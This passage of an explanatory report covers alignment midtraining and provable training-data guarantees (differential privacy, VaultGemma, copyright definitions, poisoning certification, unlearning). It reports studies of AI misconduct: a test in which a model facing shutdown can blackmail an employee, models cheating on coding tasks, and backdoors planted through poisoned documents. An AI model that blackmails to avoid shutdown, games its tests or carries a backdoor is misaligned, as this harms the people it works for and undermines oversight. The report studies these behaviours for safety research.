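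Tice and colleagues' figures warrant caution because their models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The synthetic documents were also about situations very like those in the test. When the team instead used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, the results were much worse. OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size, made bad choices only 8% of the time with the same prompt and none of these documents. It differs from the team's models in many other ways, but its score suggests that good post-training can do as well on this test.

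### Larger models and agent tasks

OpenAI repeated the experiment at a larger scale in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). It took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good documents and another on the same amount of the bad ones. A third copy received neither. OpenAI then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

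On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order but were closer together. In most of the chat tests, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. In agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may work mainly by drawing the model's attention to AI misconduct, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly.

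Anthropic had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act) and on stories about AI characters behaving admirably. They tested it in a scenario where a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

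The two companies' results do not directly contradict each other, because their methods differed. Anthropic's documents explained principles and characters' reasons for acting, while OpenAI's mostly described particular choices. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness, so it could reinforce what the documents had taught, whereas OpenAI's targeted problem-solving. Outsiders cannot easily tell which difference mattered. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, a post from the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, notes that Anthropic's report lacks the detail needed to replicate the work.

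Kutasov and colleagues also found that examples of good conduct work better when they include reasons. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, it fell to about 3%. Three million tokens of chats in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation transcripts. The chats may also generalise better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

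Even a motive that a model seems to have learned well can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate dropped to 13%.

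In conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the change. The effect of training on the documents also carried over only partly to rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. The experiment covers one simple, invented setting, mostly with a single training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect leading companies to have better methods. But real post-training data surely contain more than a few examples that conflict with a company's stated principles.

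### Choosing between the four

A rule that admits only licensed or public sources can only remove text, and removing text is the least supported way to improve a model's behaviour. It reduced toxic output in the *Pretrainer's Guide* and bad choices in *Alignment Pretraining*, but it made models easier to attack in *Safety Pretraining*. It also can't prevent a model from combining harmless material into harmful answers. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that models trained only on safe medical text could still learn to answer harmful medical questions, and that simple attacks brought out this ability.

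Rewriting training text keeps facts that removal would lose, such as the history of lynching. The evidence for rewriting comes mainly from one set of small models, where it lowered the success rate of attacks by about ten percentage points compared with removal alone. It also weakens provenance, because another model writes the new text.

Labelling leaves the original words intact, and the best evidence for this approach comes from the warning markers in *Safety Pretraining*. *Beyond Safe Data* proposes fuller labels, inserted at regular intervals, that briefly judge the safety of the preceding passage. However, behaviour tied to a label can also appear without it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a 120-billion-parameter model that AI systems give harmful advice only in a special mode, marked by a newly invented token. They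 then fine-tuned it on reckless advice with the token in the prompt. When tested without the token, the model gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't first been taught about the special mode. But prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data brought back some of the misconduct, and the method didn't work reliably in models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters. An ordinary instruction to give harmful advice, used during fine-tuning, was better at preventing reckless advice later.

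Adding good examples has produced the largest improvements, and it is the only one of the four approaches that has clearly succeeded in a test of agents. It also makes removing data less important. When Tice and colleagues' training corpus included examples of well-behaved AI, also removing the ordinary discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices after post-training only from 9% to 7%.

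## Which guarantees about a model can be proved from its training data?

Experiments with good and bad examples show how particular models behaved in particular tests, and another model might behave differently. For a few properties, researchers can prove a limit that holds for every model trained in a certain way. Each proof depends on assumptions about the data, and in practice these are usually the part most likely to be wrong.

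### Leaving a record out

The simplest guarantee is that a model doesn't depend on a record its developer excluded. Let *z* be the contents of the record, for example a patient's letter to her doctor. Let *D*(*z*) be everything that enters training if the letter says *z*, including texts, ratings, filtering decisions and starting weights. Let *M* be the training procedure, which turns data into a model with some randomness. If *D*(*z*) = *D*(*z*′) for any two versions of the letter, then

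P[*M*(*D*(*z*)) ∈ *S*] = P[*M*(*D*(*z*′)) ∈ *S*]

for every set *S* of possible models, such as those that name the patient's illness when asked. The proof is immediate, since both sides describe the same procedure with the same input.

The premise is much harder to establish. A copy or summary of the letter anywhere in the corpus makes it false, because *D*(*z*) then changes with *z*. So does synthetic text from a teacher model trained on the letter, even if the text never mentions the patient, since a different letter would have given the teacher slightly different weights. The effect on the new model may be tiny, but the guarantee holds only if there is no effect at all.

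It also can't cover every record at once, because a model that depended on none of its training data would have learned nothing.

### Limiting the effect of any one record

Differential privacy allows each record a small effect, so a developer can promise it for the whole corpus. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for all datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and every set *S* of possible models,

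P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*ᵋ P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The number ε limits how much more likely one record can make any result, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, the record has no effect.

Suppose a model trained without the patient's letter has a 1% chance of naming her illness, by a lucky guess. With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, adding the letter can raise that chance to at most *e*² × 1%, or about 7.4%.

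This assumes that only one record concerns her illness. With *n* related records, the factor becomes *e*ⁿᵋ. Two records raise the limit to about 55%, and with three the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. In the earlier example, five friends each discussed the same woman with a chatbot. If each conversation is one record, the factor for her is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The guarantee still covers each conversation individually, but it gives her practically no protection. The model may still reveal nothing about her, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

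The same arithmetic makes differential privacy a poor guarantee against poisoning. In the earlier experiments, 250 planted documents created a backdoor, and with ε = 2 the factor for that many documents is *e*⁵⁰⁰.

### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. At each training step, the program calculates how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the combined result to hide any one record's contribution. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained the model on the same 13-trillion-token data mixture as the largest Gemma 2 model. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

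The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It also included some documents up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate record. For a short document included seven times, the factor is *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. They add that where a developer knows which user each record came from, it would be better to protect each user's data as a whole. Google also tested the model for memorisation on about a million training passages and detected none.

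Privacy greatly reduced the model's abilities. The table compares its scores with those of the 2019 model GPT-2 and an ordinary Gemma model of the same size.

| Test | VaultGemma (%) | Gemma 3 1B (%) | GPT-2 1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as roughly that of ordinary models from five years earlier. Part of the gap comes from the noise added during training, which does less damage when each step averages over more records. For a given amount of computation, a developer therefore gets the best results from a much smaller model and much larger batches than in ordinary training. VaultGemma's batches held about half a million sequences.

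Google doesn't seem to have released a larger successor. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented the company's tools for private fine-tuning instead. Private fine-tuning needs far less computation than private pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorised in ordinary pretraining stays in its weights.

Differential privacy can also make a model's output less factually accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data ended. They then had it write articles on the same topics and checked each claim against the originals. For AI topics, the originals supported 37.7% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with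 ε = 8. The drop from 37.7% to 33.8% was not statistically significant. VaultGemma's articles were also less accurate than those of ordinary Gemma models.

The private models that Ramesh and colleagues tested made up false facts rather than simply leaving out rare ones. They found that private training spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, which can make wrong words more likely. A hospital that trains a model this way may therefore get better privacy but less reliable answers.

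### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

Copyright law protects the way a work is expressed, not the facts or ideas in it, so a guarantee for copyright can be looser than one for privacy. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness, which limits a model's outputs but not what its weights contain. For each copyrighted work, let *s* be a "safe" model trained without access to it. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

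*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏ *s*(*y* | *x*).

Suppose the safe model would by coincidence produce something substantially similar to a certain poem once in a trillion answers. With *k* = 10, the real model would do so at most about once in a billion answers.

To build such a model, the developer splits the data in two so that each work is in only one half, and trains a model on each. For every possible answer, the combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose each model recites a different memorised poem half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. Neither model ever recites the other's poem, so the combined model recites neither. But if both halves contain the same poem, both models may memorise it and the method fails. (The developer can allow for a known maximum number of copies by splitting the data into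 more parts.)

Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness can still permit word-for-word copying. One reason is that its limit applies to each answer separately. If every answer contains a little of a work, a user who asks enough questions can recover all of it.

The other reason is that *k* can vary with the prompt. Suppose the first model always recites a novel when given a summary of its plot, so every other answer has a probability of zero. The second model never trained on the novel, but it still gives that text a tiny, nonzero probability. The combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities for each answer, which leaves the novel as the only possible answer. Rescaling then raises its probability to 100%, even though the user supplied only the plot, which copyright doesn't protect.

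Cohen designed these models to show what the definition permits, and accepts that the method may work well in many ordinary settings. Cohen also credits Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann with the legal objection that someone who copied a work can't use the defence that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

Cohen's alternative is based on the "clean rooms" in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. It compares a user's finished work with what the same user would have produced with a model trained without the copyrighted work or anything derived from it. A user is blameless if their chance of copying with that hypothetical model is at most β. The alternative guarantees that a blameless user's chance of copying with the real model is at most κ, however many prompts they use.

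Cohen proves that differentially private training provides this guarantee if no two items in the dataset derive from the same copyrighted work. If the dataset draws on *N* copyrighted works, the limit is

κ = (*e*ᵋ*N* + 1)β + *N*δ.

With 20,000 works, ε = 2 and a β of one in a billion, the chance of copying is at most about 1 in 6,800, ignoring δ. With a β of one in a million, the limit rises to 15%. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β near these values, but nobody, including the user, can measure it.

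A fully licensed corpus may still fail the condition about derived works. If it contains ten licensed parodies of one album cover, a model could learn the original from them and reproduce it without permission. Cohen thinks a developer could check tens of thousands of items for such links, which is enough for some fine-tuning, but considers checking a pretraining corpus hopeless.

### Outvoting planted data

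Another kind of proof shows a limit on what an attacker can achieve by tampering with the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the data into many partitions, using a fixed formula that assigns each record based only on its contents. A separate classifier is trained on each partition, and the classifiers vote on each new input. Adding or removing one record changes only one partition, so it changes at most one vote.

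Suppose 220 classifiers judge whether an email is fraudulent, and the vote is 160 to 60. Each vote that changes sides reduces the gap of 100 by two, so an attacker can't change the result by adding or removing fewer than 50 records. Exactly 50 could produce a tie, which a fixed rule would settle. Altering a record counts as removing one and adding another, because the new version may belong in a different partition, so the limit for altered records is about 25. It returns to about 50 if the attacker can change only the labels and the developer uses a variant that ignores labels when assigning records to partitions.

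The developer doesn't need to start with clean data. If 20 records in this example were already poisoned, removing them would not change the vote's result. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided the trigger would not have worked without the poisoned data. But the guarantee only establishes that tampering didn't decide the vote. The result could still be wrong, because all 160 classifiers could make the same mistake without any tampering.

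Dividing the data makes each classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos, 50 classifiers voting together were right 70% of the time. For half of the test photos, the method guaranteed a correct answer against up to nine added or removed training images. With 250 classifiers, accuracy fell to 56%, and the guarantee for half of the test photos covered only five changes. The number of changes covered can't exceed half the number of classifiers, so to withstand 250 planted documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, each trained on a small fraction of the corpus.

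*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains why voting doesn't transfer easily to open-ended text. A language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so an attacker who changes the third token may change everything after it. A guarantee for the tenth token therefore applies only if the first nine stay the same. The number of possible answers is also enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens.

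An attacker can change a model's answer without making it harmful. An answer about cleaning a kitchen can safely begin with "You should" or "To sanitize", but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means the attacker can't change any token, from validity, which means the attacker can't make the model produce anything on a list of harmful outputs.

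Validity can be easier to guarantee. Suppose the vote for the next token is again 160 to 60, and no model votes for a certain harmful token. An attacker could change the winner by adding or removing about 50 records, but would need about 80 to make the harmful token win, because it starts with no votes.

Ghitu and Wicker used this approach to guarantee that an AI agent's commands to other software would be valid even if an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the training data. For models trained on people's preferences, they could guarantee stability for eight tokens, or about half a sentence. Running so many models for every token is slow, which they call an open challenge. Their method applies to post-training data, so if all the voters start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

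### Removing a source after training

Separate training also makes it easier to remove data later. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, a method that divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between them. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each slice. To delete a record, the developer returns to the weights saved before that record's slice and retrains from there without the record.

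The deletion is exact because the new model follows the same probability distribution as one that never trained on the record. With 20 equal shards, a deletion takes at most about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. However, 20 requests for records in random shards would affect about 13 shards. A developer who expects publishers to withdraw their text could instead keep each publisher's text in a single shard.

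As with exact exclusion, deleting an example does not remove its influence if another shard holds a copy. The models may also generalise less well because they are trained separately, according to a survey also called *Machine Unlearning* (2023). SISA was designed to combine classifiers by majority vote, a method that *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) found unsuitable for most of the tasks it studied.

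*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models without a vote. Its model has several "expert" modules and a router that selects which experts process each token. Every data owner starts with the same model, trained on public data, then adds a new expert and trains it on their own data while the public expert and the shared parts of the network stay fixed. This trains each new expert to work with the public one, and so with the others. Each owner also trains a short list of numbers that determines when the router uses their expert. The developer can then combine the experts without joint training, and no owner has to hand over their data.

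If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes their expert and their part of the router. Nothing else in the model depended on that owner's data, so the developer doesn't need to retrain it. The largest version had 37 billion parameters and used seven specialist datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, as stand-ins for private collections. Across 31 tests, adding the experts gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model.

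The guarantee covers an owner's dataset but not copies of the same text in the public data. As an optional step to improve the router, an owner may train a classifier to find public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developer then tunes the whole router on those documents. Unless the developer repeats this tuning after an owner leaves, the rest of the router still depends slightly on that owner's data. Deletion also doesn't affect copies of the full model that people have already downloaded.

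### What the proofs leave open about conduct

Most of these guarantees compare a model with one that the developer trained, or could have trained, without a certain record, work or piece of planted text. If that other model would flatter its users or help with fraud, the real one could do the same without violating the guarantee. An outsider would also need proof that the developer used the declared data and training procedure.

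| Guarantee | Main assumption | Unit protected | What it leaves open about conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact exclusion | Nothing used in training derives from the record | One record | Anything the model learns from other data or infers from a prompt |
| Differential privacy | Few records contain the same private fact | One record (1,024 tokens in VaultGemma) | Whether answers are true or harmless |
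| Near access-freeness | Each work is in only one part of the data | One work, in one answer | Copying over many prompts, and all conduct other than copying |
| Clean-room protection | Private training, no two items from the same work, and a careful user | Copyrighted works, over a user's whole interaction with the model | All conduct other than copying |
| Partition and vote | The attacker changes a limited number of records | One answer to one input | Whether the answer was right or safe without the attack |
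| Sharded retraining | No other shard contains a copy | One record | Any fault that a model retrained without the record would have |
| FlexOlmo | No other dataset contains a copy, and the router keeps no trace | One owner's dataset | Anything learned from the public data or the remaining experts |
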